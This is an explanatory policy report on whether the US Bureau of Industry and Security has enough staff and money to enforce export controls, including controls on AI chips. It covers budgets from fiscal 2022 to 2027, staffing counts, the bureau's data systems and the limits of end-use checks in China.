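# Does the US Have the Staff and Money to Enforce Its Export Controls? The Debate over the Bureau of Industry and Security

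## What BIS enforcement consists of and what Congress has paid for it since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses and polices exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its rules cover radars, some firearms and, most prominently in recent years, advanced artificial intelligence chips, whose sale to China the United States restricts. A few hundred people enforce those rules, and at most a few dozen of them work abroad. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations have told Congress that this is too few. Others respond that the Chinese government can limit inspections in China no matter how many inspectors BIS employs, or that management and political direction limit enforcement more than a lack of money does.

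The money has grown, unevenly. Congress gave BIS $141 million in its regular budget for fiscal 2022 and $235 million for fiscal 2026, and the Trump administration wants $450 million for fiscal 2027. (The US government's fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and takes the name of the year in which it ends.)

### Licensing and enforcement

One of BIS's two main arms, Export Administration, writes the rules and decides on licences. Its engineers and analysts assess applications from companies that want to ship a controlled item to a buyer or country for which the rules require a licence. The departments of Defense, Energy and State can each recommend approval or denial, and disagreements go up to an interagency panel. BIS processed 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive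 branch for Congress.

Export Enforcement checks whether exporters and their customers follow those decisions, and whether anyone is shipping without a licence. Much of its work concerns diversion, the transfer of a controlled item to a user or country other than the one declared or permitted. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, cited one such case in his testimony to Congress, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), in which prosecutors had charged three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme to move servers containing advanced chips through Southeast Asia.

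This arm's special agents are criminal investigators with law enforcement powers, normally based in the United States. BIS had about 150 of them in 2025, according to its budget submission to Congress that year, *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*. They work from nine field offices and three smaller ones, and some share offices with the FBI and other agencies in cities where BIS has no office. Analysts, mostly in an Office of Enforcement Analysis, look for suspicious foreign buyers and generate leads. Export control officers are enforcement officials posted at US missions abroad, and each covers a country or region. A separate small office polices American companies' participation in foreign boycotts, chiefly of Israel, and has little to do with chips.

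The officers' main task is the end-use check, a visit to a foreign buyer or recipient to confirm that it is genuine and uses an American item as declared. BIS does a pre-licence check while deciding on an application, to see whether the buyer and the proposed deal match the paperwork. After the goods have left, a post-shipment verification is done to see whether they are where they should be and are being used as the licence allows. Special agents fly out to do these checks in places that no export control officer covers. BIS reported completing more than 1,440 checks of both kinds in 60 countries in a single year.

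An officer's findings can put a company on one of two lists. The Unverified List names foreign parties whose legitimacy or use of American items BIS could not confirm. The harsher Entity List names foreign organisations that the government reasonably believes are involved, or at serious risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Nobody may send these organisations controlled American items without a licence, which BIS often refuses.

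The work of the two arms overlaps. Agents who want a search warrant or an indictment usually need an engineer to determine that the item required a licence, and perhaps to testify to that in court. Those engineers belong to Export Administration, which had 33 technical staff on this work in 2025, so some of the licensing budget in practice pays for enforcement. Since 2022 BIS has also housed an office that keeps foreign adversaries' technology, such as Chinese software in cars, out of American supply chains. The BIS budget also pays for the investigations behind many of the administration's tariffs. Total BIS funding can therefore rise without an increase for export enforcement.

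### The budget since fiscal 2022

Each year the president requests an amount for BIS, the House and Senate appropriations committees each propose their own, and Congress sets the final amount, called an appropriation, by law. The bill that funds BIS also covers the Justice Department, NASA and the rest of the Commerce Department.

| Fiscal year | President's request (from 2025) | House committee (from 2026) | Senate committee (from 2026) | Enacted |
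|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | | | $141m, plus $22.1m in a Ukraine supplemental |
| 2023 | | | | $191m |
| 2024 | | | | $191m |
| 2025 | $223m | | | $191m, of which the White House withheld $20m |
| 2026 | $303m | $303m | $211m | $235m |
| 2027 | $450m | $450m | $414.2m (draft) | No full-year law; stopgap to 11 December 2026 |

GAO calculated that BIS's appropriation grew by about $97 million between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024, with about $58 million of that increase coming in 2022 and 2023. BIS spent those two years' increases mainly on enforcing the controls that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and on setting up the supply-chain office. That office received 104 of the 182 positions BIS added over the whole period.

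Congress then held the budget flat, giving BIS $191 million in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which was a cut after inflation. In 2024, Export Enforcement received $86 million of this, or 45 percent. Export Administration received $74 million, and the management account, which includes the supply-chain office, received $31 million. The Biden administration requested $223 million for 2025, but Congress never passed a regular budget for that year. In March 2025 it passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded near the previous year's level, which kept BIS at $191 million for the rest of the year.

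### The $20 million that the White House withheld

Congress labelled $20 million of that $191 million as emergency spending, although it paid for BIS's ordinary operations. Emergency money does not count against the legal limits on annual spending, so appropriators could use it to give agencies more than those limits allowed.

But under the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act, which BIS's appropriation cites for the emergency designation, the president must also designate an amount as an emergency requirement after Congress does. In March 2025 President Trump declined to do so for some of the emergency amounts in the new law, including BIS's, and the White House Office of Management and Budget withheld the money. BIS stood to lose about a tenth of its budget halfway through the year.

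The legal dispute was over whether a president may approve some of the emergency designations Congress makes and reject others. The argument for the White House is that Congress makes these designations account by account, and requiring the president to agree would mean little if he could not reject a particular one. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Patty Murray, its senior Democrat, objected based on the wording of the 2025 law, which made the emergency money available only if the president designated all of the amounts in it. They read this to mean that he had to accept all of the designations or none. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, also objected, as did Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls.

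The senators' reading fits the text better. The general statute gives the president a say, but the specific law set the terms on which he could exercise it, and the word "all" would seem to add nothing if he could leave some amounts out. An all-or-nothing rule also has an obvious purpose, since a president who wants any of the money then has to take the rest. A power to choose among the items would come close to the line-item veto that the Supreme Court struck down in 1998.

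It is less clear whether BIS ultimately received the $20 million. The Commerce Department's *FY2026 Presidents Budget Request Control Table* (2025), current as of 30 May, lists BIS's fiscal 2025 funding as $190.1 million. That is almost the full appropriation, and a permanent loss of the $20 million would have left about $171 million. But the figure is an estimate of what BIS was entitled to, and it does not prove that the White House released the cash. In its request for 2026, the administration asked Congress to delete the emergency clause and fund BIS entirely with non-emergency money, and neither committee's text for 2027 contains such a clause.

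That same request sought an extra $112 million for BIS, more than five times the $20 million the White House had withheld from the bureau months earlier. The withholding was most likely part of a fight over emergency designations and presidential power that affected several agencies, rather than a dispute about how large BIS should be.

### The fights over 2026 and 2027

The 2026 request put nearly all of the new money into enforcement, with $106 million and 226 positions for that work and $6 million and 19 positions for engineers in the licensing arm. The request would have paid for 193 more special agents and 18 more export control officers. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that Kessler defended it before a House subcommittee in June 2025, when most federal agencies faced steep cuts.

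The House committee approved the full $303 million that BIS had sought. In July 2025 the Senate committee voted 19–10 for a bill with $211 million for BIS, $20 million above the 2025 level, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The final law provided $235 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*, so BIS got $44 million of the $112 million increase it had sought. The head of BIS enforcement still thanked Congress for the extra resources in February 2026 testimony published by the Commerce Department (2026).

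By Kessler's figures, Export Enforcement's budget for 2026 was $122 million, so it received about $36 million of the $44 million increase in that compromise.

For 2027 the administration raised its request by half, to $450 million. Of that, $301 million would go to Export Enforcement, a one-year increase of 147 percent for that arm. Another $11.7 million would pay for engineers and technical experts to support the agents, and $20 million would fund the tariff investigations. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told a House subcommittee that fines would cover the cost of the new agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

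The House Appropriations Committee again matched the request. It approved the bill 32 to 28 on 13 May 2026, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026), but the vote was on the whole bill and so is weak evidence of support for BIS. The committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) would let BIS keep $180 million of the $450 million until it is spent, whereas most appropriations lapse after a set period. That would matter to an agency trying to hire several hundred people, because recruitment seldom follows the fiscal calendar.

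Senate appropriators have become more willing to increase BIS's budget since 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), published on 12 November, would give BIS $414,189,000, which is $36 million less than the request but 76 percent more than the 2026 level. The text is still a draft for markup, the session at which committee members amend a bill and vote on it. The gap between the House and Senate committees' figures was $92 million in the previous round and is now well under half that, and both committees would give BIS far more than it has ever had.

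None of this is law. On 1 September 2026 the House cleared a continuing resolution that funds the government until 11 December (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). It keeps agencies at existing funding levels, which for BIS means an annual rate of about $235 million unless the law makes an exception for it. In early December another stopgap looked likely. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quoted Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, who expected one lasting until February or March and had heard nobody talk about finishing the regular bills. The White House had reportedly suggested 31 March. If the stopgap ran until then, half of fiscal 2027 would be over before BIS could count on any of the new money.

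### Funded posts and people in post

Most of the staffing figures in this debate count positions that Congress has funded, including vacant ones. Export Enforcement had 171 such positions in fiscal 2013 and 247 in fiscal 2024. BIS asked for 226 more for 2026 and received 52. Kessler put the 2026 total at 299 and said that the 2027 request would raise it to 669.

BIS has fewer people at work than funded positions. GAO found that 52 of the bureau's 585 funded positions, about 9 percent, were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024, and that the vacancies were spread evenly across licensing, enforcement and the supply-chain office. Depending on whether "evenly" means equal numbers or equal rates, Export Enforcement was probably short 17 to 22 people and had 225 to 230 on staff. Kessler's testimony gives no comparable figure for 2026, so it is unclear how many of the 299 positions BIS has filled.

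New posts also take time to become working staff. BIS expected that all 226 enforcement positions for 2026, had Congress granted them, would have provided 176 full-time equivalents in the first year, or the work of 176 people employed all year. Temporary funding can help fill vacancies. BIS created 57 temporary positions with the 2022 Ukraine supplemental and, over the next two years, moved 56 of them into vacant permanent posts, including 26 in enforcement.

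BIS had about 11 export control officers abroad in September 2024. By mid-2025 it had 12, in Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt, Helsinki and Ottawa, and wanted to bring the total to 30. In July 2026 Kessler put the number of enforcement officials stationed overseas at 25 and asked for 65. If all 25 were in place, BIS had doubled its presence abroad in about a year on less than half the budget increase it had requested. But the figure may include posts that BIS had funded and not yet filled, because Kessler gave it alongside a count of positions while explaining what an appropriation would buy.

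Accounts of the 2027 request disagree about its size. *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026), from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, quotes the budget document as seeking $450 million and 1,077 positions. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, a legal note, presents the 1,077 as additional posts, which would nearly triple the agency. The 1,077 is the total, including existing positions. BIS used the same wording a year earlier, when it requested "$303 million and 830 positions", and the tables in that submission show that the 830 consisted of 585 existing positions and 245 new ones. The 2027 figures are consistent with this. The request would add 370 positions in enforcement, 38 for engineers and 40 for tariff work, or 448 in all. That leaves 629 existing positions, close to the 637 reached by adding the 52 new enforcement posts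 of 2026 to the 585 of 2024.

Published breakdowns of the 370 enforcement posts differ. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg listed 290 more agents, 57 people to generate leads and help prosecute cases, and 40 more export control officers, a total of 387. Roll Call reported 290 agents and 23 support specialists. The agents, the support specialists and the 57 others add up to 370, so BIS probably counted the 40 officers abroad within those groups.

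The agents and support specialists together would cost nearly $152 million, or a little under half a million dollars per post. The cost per post in the 2026 request was about the same. At that rate, the $36 million difference between the Senate draft and the House bill would amount to roughly 75 enforcement posts if Congress took it all out of enforcement.

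## The case that BIS is too small for its task

Officials in the Biden and Trump administrations have made much the same case for a larger BIS. In 2022 the United States imposed sweeping export controls on Russia and restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which gave both countries strong reasons to evade the rules. BIS had to write the new rules, decide on licences and catch violators, while Congress held its budget at $191 million from 2023 to 2025. On this view, agents never get to some of their leads, and no one checks on many of the foreign companies that receive American goods.

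### What officials have said

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, made the best-known version of the argument at the Reagan National Defense Forum on 2 December 2023. She said that her $200 million budget for export controls was "like the cost of a few fighter jets" (Fortune, 2023) and that BIS had the same budget as a decade earlier (Breaking Defense, 2023). The comparison shows how little BIS costs beside military equipment, but not how many agents it needs. Kevin Wolf, a former head of licensing at BIS, had told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that May that the bureau needed at least double its budget (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears*, 2023).

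The heads of BIS's two arms appeared before the same subcommittee on 12 December 2023. Matthew Axelrod, who ran enforcement, twice called his resources "finite" in his *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (2023) and described how he rationed them. BIS had begun to settle lesser violations without fines and now judged its managers partly on how closely their offices' work matched the highest priorities. Money from the 2022 Ukraine supplemental had helped him post officers to Finland and Taiwan. Thea Kendler, who ran licensing, thanked Congress for the same money in her *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023) but otherwise said little about resources. Committee members spent much of the hearing on a deal involving China's Ministry of Public Security, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *House Panel Grills BIS Leaders*.

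Kevin Kurland, Axelrod's deputy, prepared testimony dated 23 January 2024 for a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee. The *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland* (2024) lists 11 export control officers in nine locations and more than 1,500 end-use checks in 2023, a record. Kurland focused on results and told senators that no other federal agency had so broad a set of tools for enforcing export controls. He also submitted a nearly identical text dated 10 April, the date Senate staff later gave for the hearing.

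Alan Estevez, then the under secretary heading BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2024 that the bureau's caseload had doubled, its systems were antiquated and its budget had been flat for ten years, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) cited his testimony that BIS was issuing 40,000 licences a year, twice as many as in 2012, and that exports requiring a licence had grown by about 126 percent since 2014. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeks 17% Budget Hike in FY 2025* (2024) reported that the administration was asking for $32 million more for fiscal 2025, after Congress had refused an increase of about $30 million for 2024. Estevez also told the committee that BIS had kept pace and had set records for convictions and inspections, which may have made the request seem less urgent.

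Kendler made a fuller case to the Senate Banking Committee on 25 July 2024 (*Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, 2024). She said that total US exports had risen by about 28 percent between 2013 and 2023, while exports under BIS licences had risen by about 222 percent. Her staff used a licensing system from 2006, and the enforcement arm used a system from 2008. She said that BIS had only 150 agents to counter hostile states and that an increase was overdue. She also asked for money for better data, technical experts and work with allies.

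Axelrod said that September, at an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that BIS had no officer in South America and sometimes flew US-based agents to Brazil and elsewhere instead, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says*. He wanted to fix this "when we have the budget to do it".

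Estevez's successor, Jeffrey Kessler, made the same argument under the new administration. He told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that the requested increase would be the largest investment in BIS's history, Axios reported. On 14 July 2026 he went further, telling the House Foreign Affairs Committee that enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle, and more than their counterparts at similar agencies. He said the enforcement unit "should be orders of magnitude larger". A tenfold increase would mean almost 3,000 positions, and a hundredfold increase almost 30,000. The budget he was defending would only slightly more than double the unit, so the phrase is best read as emphasis.

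### The Senate investigation

The most detailed support from outside the bureau comes from a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (18 December 2024). The staff began in September 2023 by asking why American chips kept turning up in Russian weapons. Over 15 months they collected thousands of pages of records from BIS and four chipmakers (AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments), including data on the companies' exports to Russia and ten countries that might be passing chips on to it. They interviewed current and former officials and groups that trace weapon parts, and in August 2024 they had BIS demonstrate its computer systems. Most of their evidence on what BIS could not afford came from BIS's own letters and briefings.

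The staff concluded that BIS could not afford enough end-use checks. BIS flies pairs of agents, called Sentinel teams, to countries outside any export control officer's region. A team usually completes 25 to 30 checks in a week. These trips have no budget line of their own, so BIS takes the money from elsewhere and can check companies in each of these countries only every two or three years. Officials told the staff they would do significantly more checks if they could hire more officers abroad.

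In about a quarter of all checks, BIS finds a violation or false information, or cannot confirm what happened to the goods. That high rate suggests that more checks would uncover more diversion. But BIS aims its checks at companies it already has reason to suspect, so additional checks would probably find problems less often.

The staff's main example was the Caucasus. Of the 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion that BIS carried out in fiscal 2022 and 2023, five were in Armenia and none were in Georgia. Yet the four companies' combined exports to those two countries nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022, and by 2023 their exports to Armenia were nearly 12 times the 2021 level.

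This example is weaker evidence of a staff shortage than it looks. By BIS's account, Sentinel teams did about a fifth of the 1,304 checks. At their usual pace, those roughly 260 checks would take about ten trips in two years and some 20 weeks of agents' time in the field. Preparation and follow-up take more time, and every trip takes agents away from their cases. Even so, one team could have done five times as many checks in Armenia in a week as BIS did there in two years. BIS may have noticed the shift in trade late, or had more pressing targets elsewhere. In either case, a larger staff would not have guaranteed that BIS sent anyone to Armenia.

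Half of the study's findings were about powers that BIS already had and did not use:

- BIS did not require chip companies to include any particular safeguards in their compliance programmes. Between fiscal 2022 and May 2024 it reviewed the programmes of only four semiconductor-related companies, all of them voluntarily.
- The law lets BIS treat a violation as "knowing", which can bring heavier penalties, if a company was aware of a high probability that it would occur. BIS had never brought a case on that basis.
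- Axelrod had said in January 2024 that larger fines were close. Eleven months later BIS had announced none.

The staff recommended that Congress fund BIS adequately and that BIS speed up its plans for larger fines, bring "knowing" cases against companies that ignore warning signs, make specific parts of compliance programmes mandatory, and require regular outside reviews of those programmes. They endorsed BIS's own proposal for about $75 million more each year and a single payment of $100 million for computer systems. Some of the other recommendations would also require staff. BIS could leave the compliance reviews to independent auditors, as banking regulators do with money-laundering controls, but someone at BIS would still have to read the results and act on them.

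### What analysts cannot do with their present tools

The case for better data systems goes back to CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, published in 2022 and based on interviews with more than 50 officials, executives and technical experts. Smugglers hide behind shell companies. Former officials said the Russian or Chinese military can set one up in days. BIS may take years to expose it. To put a company on the Entity List, an analyst must document its ties to, for example, a foreign military, along with its technology, licensing history and the likely effect of cutting it off. That takes weeks or months, and the owner can then open another company.

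Much of the evidence is in company registers, customs records, shipping data and tax filings, and analysts had to look for it mostly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. They had no automatic way to find out that a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe shared a phone number with a supplier of engines to the Russian military, or that a Chinese company had bought a customer BIS had already approved. The main trade database crashed so often that running the same search twice could return different records. The Commerce Department's own data covered only direct exports from the United States, so it left out the later leg of a shipment that went through a third country. One interviewee estimated that enforcement officers spent 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analysing it.

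Senate staff found the same problems in August 2024, along with others. A licensing officer could not sort cases or mark one as related to Russian sanctions, and could search for only one company at a time. Some search fields needed an exact match, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company filed under "Incorporated". To get a complete answer, several analysts ran overlapping searches, exported the results to Excel and compared their spreadsheets. The agents' case system rejected Excel files and could not search the text inside documents, so agents had to open each one.

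CSIS proposed spending an extra $25 million a year for five years on data, software and analysts who could use them. It also proposed $18.4 million a year for 48 more enforcement positions and $1.2 million for secure office space, for a total of $44.6 million a year. It paired the new tools with more enforcement staff because better tools produce more leads, and analysts were already finding more suspicious companies than agents could inspect.

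The faults in BIS's data systems are more certain than the gains CSIS promised from fixing them. CSIS expected analysts to become 5 to 10 times more productive, but reversing the split between searching and analysis would only quadruple the time they spend on analysis, and CSIS offered no trial to explain the rest. One of the study's two funders was Accrete AI, which sells AI software for analysing data. Still, the Senate staff saw the faults for themselves, and BIS itself estimated that repairs would cost $25 million a year for four years, or $100 million in all, compared with the $125 million CSIS proposed over five. For fiscal 2025 BIS asked for only $3.5 million to begin modernising its systems, according to GAO. Congress's increase for 2026, $44 million and 52 enforcement posts, was close to the CSIS figures but came four years late, and Kessler did not say in his 2026 testimony how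 much of the money had gone into data systems.

### Whether the workload figures support the argument

BIS gave GAO figures for selected activities in fiscal 2013 and 2023.

| Activity | 2013 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | +53% |
| Rulings on whether a licence is needed | 2,222 | 3,411 | +54% |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 | +151% |
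| Requests to classify an item | 5,577 | 3,700 | −34% |
| Reviews of which agency controls an item | 1,203 | 191 | −84% |
| End-use checks | 1,033 | 1,509 | +46% |
| Preventive actions, and cases leading to charges | 1,403 | 1,846 | +32% |

Licence applications grew substantially over the decade, but the growth began before 2022. According to figures CSIS cited, BIS processed 37,895 applications in fiscal 2020 and 41,446 in fiscal 2021, more than it did in 2023. BIS expected the October 2022 chip rules to add at least 1,600 applications a year, or about 4 percent. Applications to export to China fell by 26 percent in 2022 and 11 percent in 2023, partly because companies stopped applying for licences they expected BIS to refuse.

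The applications that remained were probably harder. Kendler reported that the average China case took 76 days in 2021 and 92 days in 2023. Those figures count elapsed days, including time at other departments, rather than the hours BIS staff worked. Over the last year of that period, the average for all other countries fell from 43 days to 31. The growth in the value of licensed exports, which officials often cited, is an even weaker measure of workload, because one licence can cover a small shipment or a very large one.

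Judging by staffing, the strain is mainly in licensing. Export Administration had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, so almost the same number of people handled about 50 percent more applications. Export Enforcement's positions grew by 44 percent over those years, about as fast as the number of end-use checks and faster than the numbers of preventive actions and cases. By these figures, each enforcement employee was doing roughly as much work in 2023 as a decade earlier.

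The enforcement figures do not refute Kessler, because they count what BIS did and not what it left undone. An agency with too few agents completes few checks and opens few cases, so its workload looks manageable. Testing his claim would require knowing how many leads BIS receives, how many it drops for lack of staff, and how many cases each agent carries, along with comparable figures for other agencies. None of the officials gave these numbers to Congress, BIS did not include them in the data it gave GAO, and it does not appear to publish them. The closest evidence of work left undone is one former official's estimate, given to CSIS, that thousands of companies belonged on the Entity List but were missing because BIS lacked the staff to research them.

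BIS told GAO that it had used a staffing model in March 2024 to work out how many people it needed. When GAO asked for the underlying analysis, BIS did not include the model in what it supplied. So there is good evidence that enforcement is thin in particular places, but almost none that BIS needs any particular number of agents.

GAO found that BIS's funding rose by 52 percent after inflation between fiscal 2013 and 2024, so Raimondo was wrong to call the bureau's overall budget flat. The Senate staff, relying on a letter from BIS, made the narrower claim that funding for core export controls had been flat after inflation since 2010. The growth is smaller without the new supply-chain office. In 2024 the licensing and enforcement arms alone had $160 million, 26 percent more than the roughly $127 million, in 2024 prices, that GAO's figures imply for the whole bureau in 2013. Congress had also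 cancelled $8.2 million of the 2013 budget, and without that cut the increase would be about 16 percent. Funding therefore grew modestly over 11 years in which applications rose by half.

The argument was strongest between 2023 and 2025, when the budget was frozen and inflation reduced its value each year. But Export Enforcement's funding rose by about 42 percent between 2024 and 2026, much faster than prices.

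Its duties are also still growing. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access to computing power, summarised in the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Until then, a Chinese company could generally rent time on advanced chips in a third country without an export licence. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in Macau or a country on a BIS list that includes China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses for chips, or roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS will have to process these licences and also look for data centres that break the rule. An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips,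 but finding out who is renting them from abroad means examining contracts, customer records and corporate ownership, the kind of work BIS's analysts are worst equipped to do.

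## Whether inspections in China can work at any staffing level

BIS can inspect a company in China only if the Chinese government agrees. The government allowed no inspections for more than two years before October 2022, even though BIS had officers in Beijing, and hiring more officers would not have changed that. Inspections have since resumed, which gives a better idea of what they can achieve and what would still limit them if BIS had all the staff it wanted.

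### How a check in China works

BIS decides which companies to check. Kurland told senators that its analysts choose them based on the technology, the user and the likely use, with priority for goods such as artificial intelligence hardware, drone electronics and machine tools. BIS may check a company named in a licence application or one that has already received American goods, with or without a licence.

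China's Ministry of Commerce may know about a deal before BIS asks to inspect the goods. For many controlled goods worth more than $50,000, the exporter must have the Chinese buyer obtain an end-user statement from the ministry, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*.

BIS then sends the Chinese government a request. This procedure dates from April 2004, when BIS and the ministry reached an agreement on these visits. USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004) reported that China had frustrated American inspection teams for years before that. In it, Kenneth Juster, then the head of BIS, said that visits were becoming more routine.

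The agreement is classified, but the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) described its main terms in a review of BIS. Only one full-time export control officer may carry out checks in China. BIS has 180 days after a shipment to request a visit, whereas in other countries its officers can inspect goods for up to five years with few restrictions. China can refuse any request. When it accepts one, more than 100 days can pass before the visit, and the majority thought the wait should ideally be no more than 24 hours. The majority did not mention whether ministry officials have to attend.

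These terms give a company ample opportunity to divert what it bought. If servers arrive in January and BIS has not asked to see them by July, the company can move them in August, when the agreement no longer gives BIS the right to ask. If BIS does ask in time, the company may have three months to prepare, though moving servers takes only days.

If the goods have already arrived, the officer asks on site whether the company has used them up or sent them on. An unfavourable result puts the company on a watch list, which BIS uses to choose licence applications for closer review, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Agents in the United States also visit the exporter to find out what it knew. An officer can see that a rack of chips is where it should be, but it is much harder to see what the chips are used for, because the same hardware can run a shopping site at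 one time and a weapons simulation at another.

### The October 2022 deadlines

On 7 October 2022, the day BIS announced its chip controls, Axelrod set deadlines for governments that delay inspections. A government has 60 days from BIS's request to allow a check on a company. If it doesn't, BIS may put the company on the Unverified List. Exporters selling to that company must then keep extra records and can no longer use the exceptions that let some controlled goods ship without a licence. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS may move the company to the Entity List.

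Companies are penalized when their governments miss the deadlines. In the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) acknowledged that some checks fail for reasons unrelated to the company's cooperation. Penalizing companies anyway was part of the design, since a Chinese manufacturer that depends on American parts has good reason to press its government to let the inspectors in.

BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List the same day, including Yangtze Memory Technologies, a large maker of memory chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022). For companies already on the list, the second 60-day period began immediately, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, so it ended on 6 December.

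The pressure seems to have worked quickly. In November Che Pan reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese companies were asking US officials to check them. On 6 December Estevez said at a CSIS event that the ministry had become "more forthcoming", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). He added that he had seen such changes before and could not say how long this one would last.

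It lasted for at least a year. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears* reports that Axelrod told senators in 2023 that BIS had completed more than 90 checks since the change. Kurland later gave a total for the first full year.

| Period | Checks in China |
|---|---|
| 2016 to 2021 | about 55 a year on average |
| More than two years before October 2022 | none |
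| October 2022 to October 2023 | more than 130 |

The House committee's average for 2016 to 2021 includes more than a year when China allowed no checks. Outside that period, BIS did roughly 70 checks a year, so the total after the new policy was almost double the old rate.

China's pandemic restrictions were in force for most of the period without checks and may partly explain it. But Estevez reported better cooperation just as China was starting to lift the restrictions, and companies had begun asking for checks weeks earlier. The deadlines therefore probably also helped, although the reopening must have made it easier to reach 130.

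BIS did this without any reported increase in officers. The House committee counted two officers in China between 2016 and 2021, although the agreement allowed only one to work full time, and it did not explain the discrepancy. Kurland also listed two in Beijing in January 2024, plus one in Hong Kong. The Beijing office also covers South Korea, according to a BIS page on the programme. Even so, 130 checks is about five weeks' work for one of BIS's travelling teams elsewhere. The main limit on the number of checks in China was almost certainly how many visits the ministry would schedule.

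The policy had less effect on companies that did not mind losing American supplies, or whose governments would not cooperate at all. BIS first used the second deadline against nine Russian companies, according to LexBlog, and eventually moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. Kurland mentioned no Chinese company that BIS had moved in the same way. But delays in China continued, since he said that BIS had put 31 parties there on the Unverified List during 2023 because it could not schedule timely checks.

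BIS also took 27 entities off the Unverified List after confirming that they were genuine, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. The removals let honest trade resume and leave fewer suspects. They also suggest a bias in the results, because companies with a real business to protect will push for a check, whereas owners can simply abandon a front company.

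BIS does not appear to have published a total for China after October 2023, or a separate one for Hong Kong. Congress may now have better figures. President Trump has signed a law requiring the Commerce Department to report every year to two congressional committees on certain licence applications and end-use checks, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*.

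### The critics' case and the technical threshold

The House committee's majority thought checks on these terms were close to useless. It compared the average of 55 checks a year with about 4,000 active licences for China, and concluded that BIS was verifying less than 1.5 percent of them. The 130 checks of 2022–23 would raise that to just over 3 percent. Steve Coonen, a former Defense Department export control official, told the committee that the agreement "serves as an invitation for diversion" because it gives the United States no effective way to confirm who is using its goods in China.

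Checking companies remotely had also become harder. The committee noted that China had cut off or restricted foreign access to company registration databases, and that in March 2023 the authorities had raided the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies, and detained five of its local staff. An officer who knows little about a company's owners before a visit is less likely to notice that something is wrong.

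Even an unannounced visit by an officer with a full file would show only what a company was doing that day. A chip factory might pass the inspection and sell its output to a missile maker the following year, without moving the American tools inside. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to have civilian companies and universities contribute technology to the armed forces, makes such later uses more likely. Neither more officers nor better access would solve this problem.

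The committee recommended that the Commerce Department renegotiate the agreement or restrict exports to China further. Its chairman, Michael McCaul, went beyond that in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023). He argued that officials should assume China will divert any militarily useful item to its armed forces, and should at least deny licences for everything controlled on national security grounds.

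The same release described BIS as understaffed and proposed licence fees to help pay for enforcement, so McCaul did not present this as an alternative to hiring. A former official had told committee staff that BIS had one employee proficient in Mandarin during the official's time there. BIS could fix that shortage without China's permission, and doing so would help with Chinese-language records wherever the company was based.

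Estevez, whose bureau the committee was criticising, agreed with much of this diagnosis. He told the committee in March 2024 that, because of military-civil fusion, he could not tell how chips would be used in China. He called listing individual companies a game of "whack-a-mole". According to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, he preferred a technical threshold, with no sales to China of any chip above a set level of performance. Exporters can tell whether a chip exceeds such a threshold, and BIS does not have to guess at anyone's intentions.

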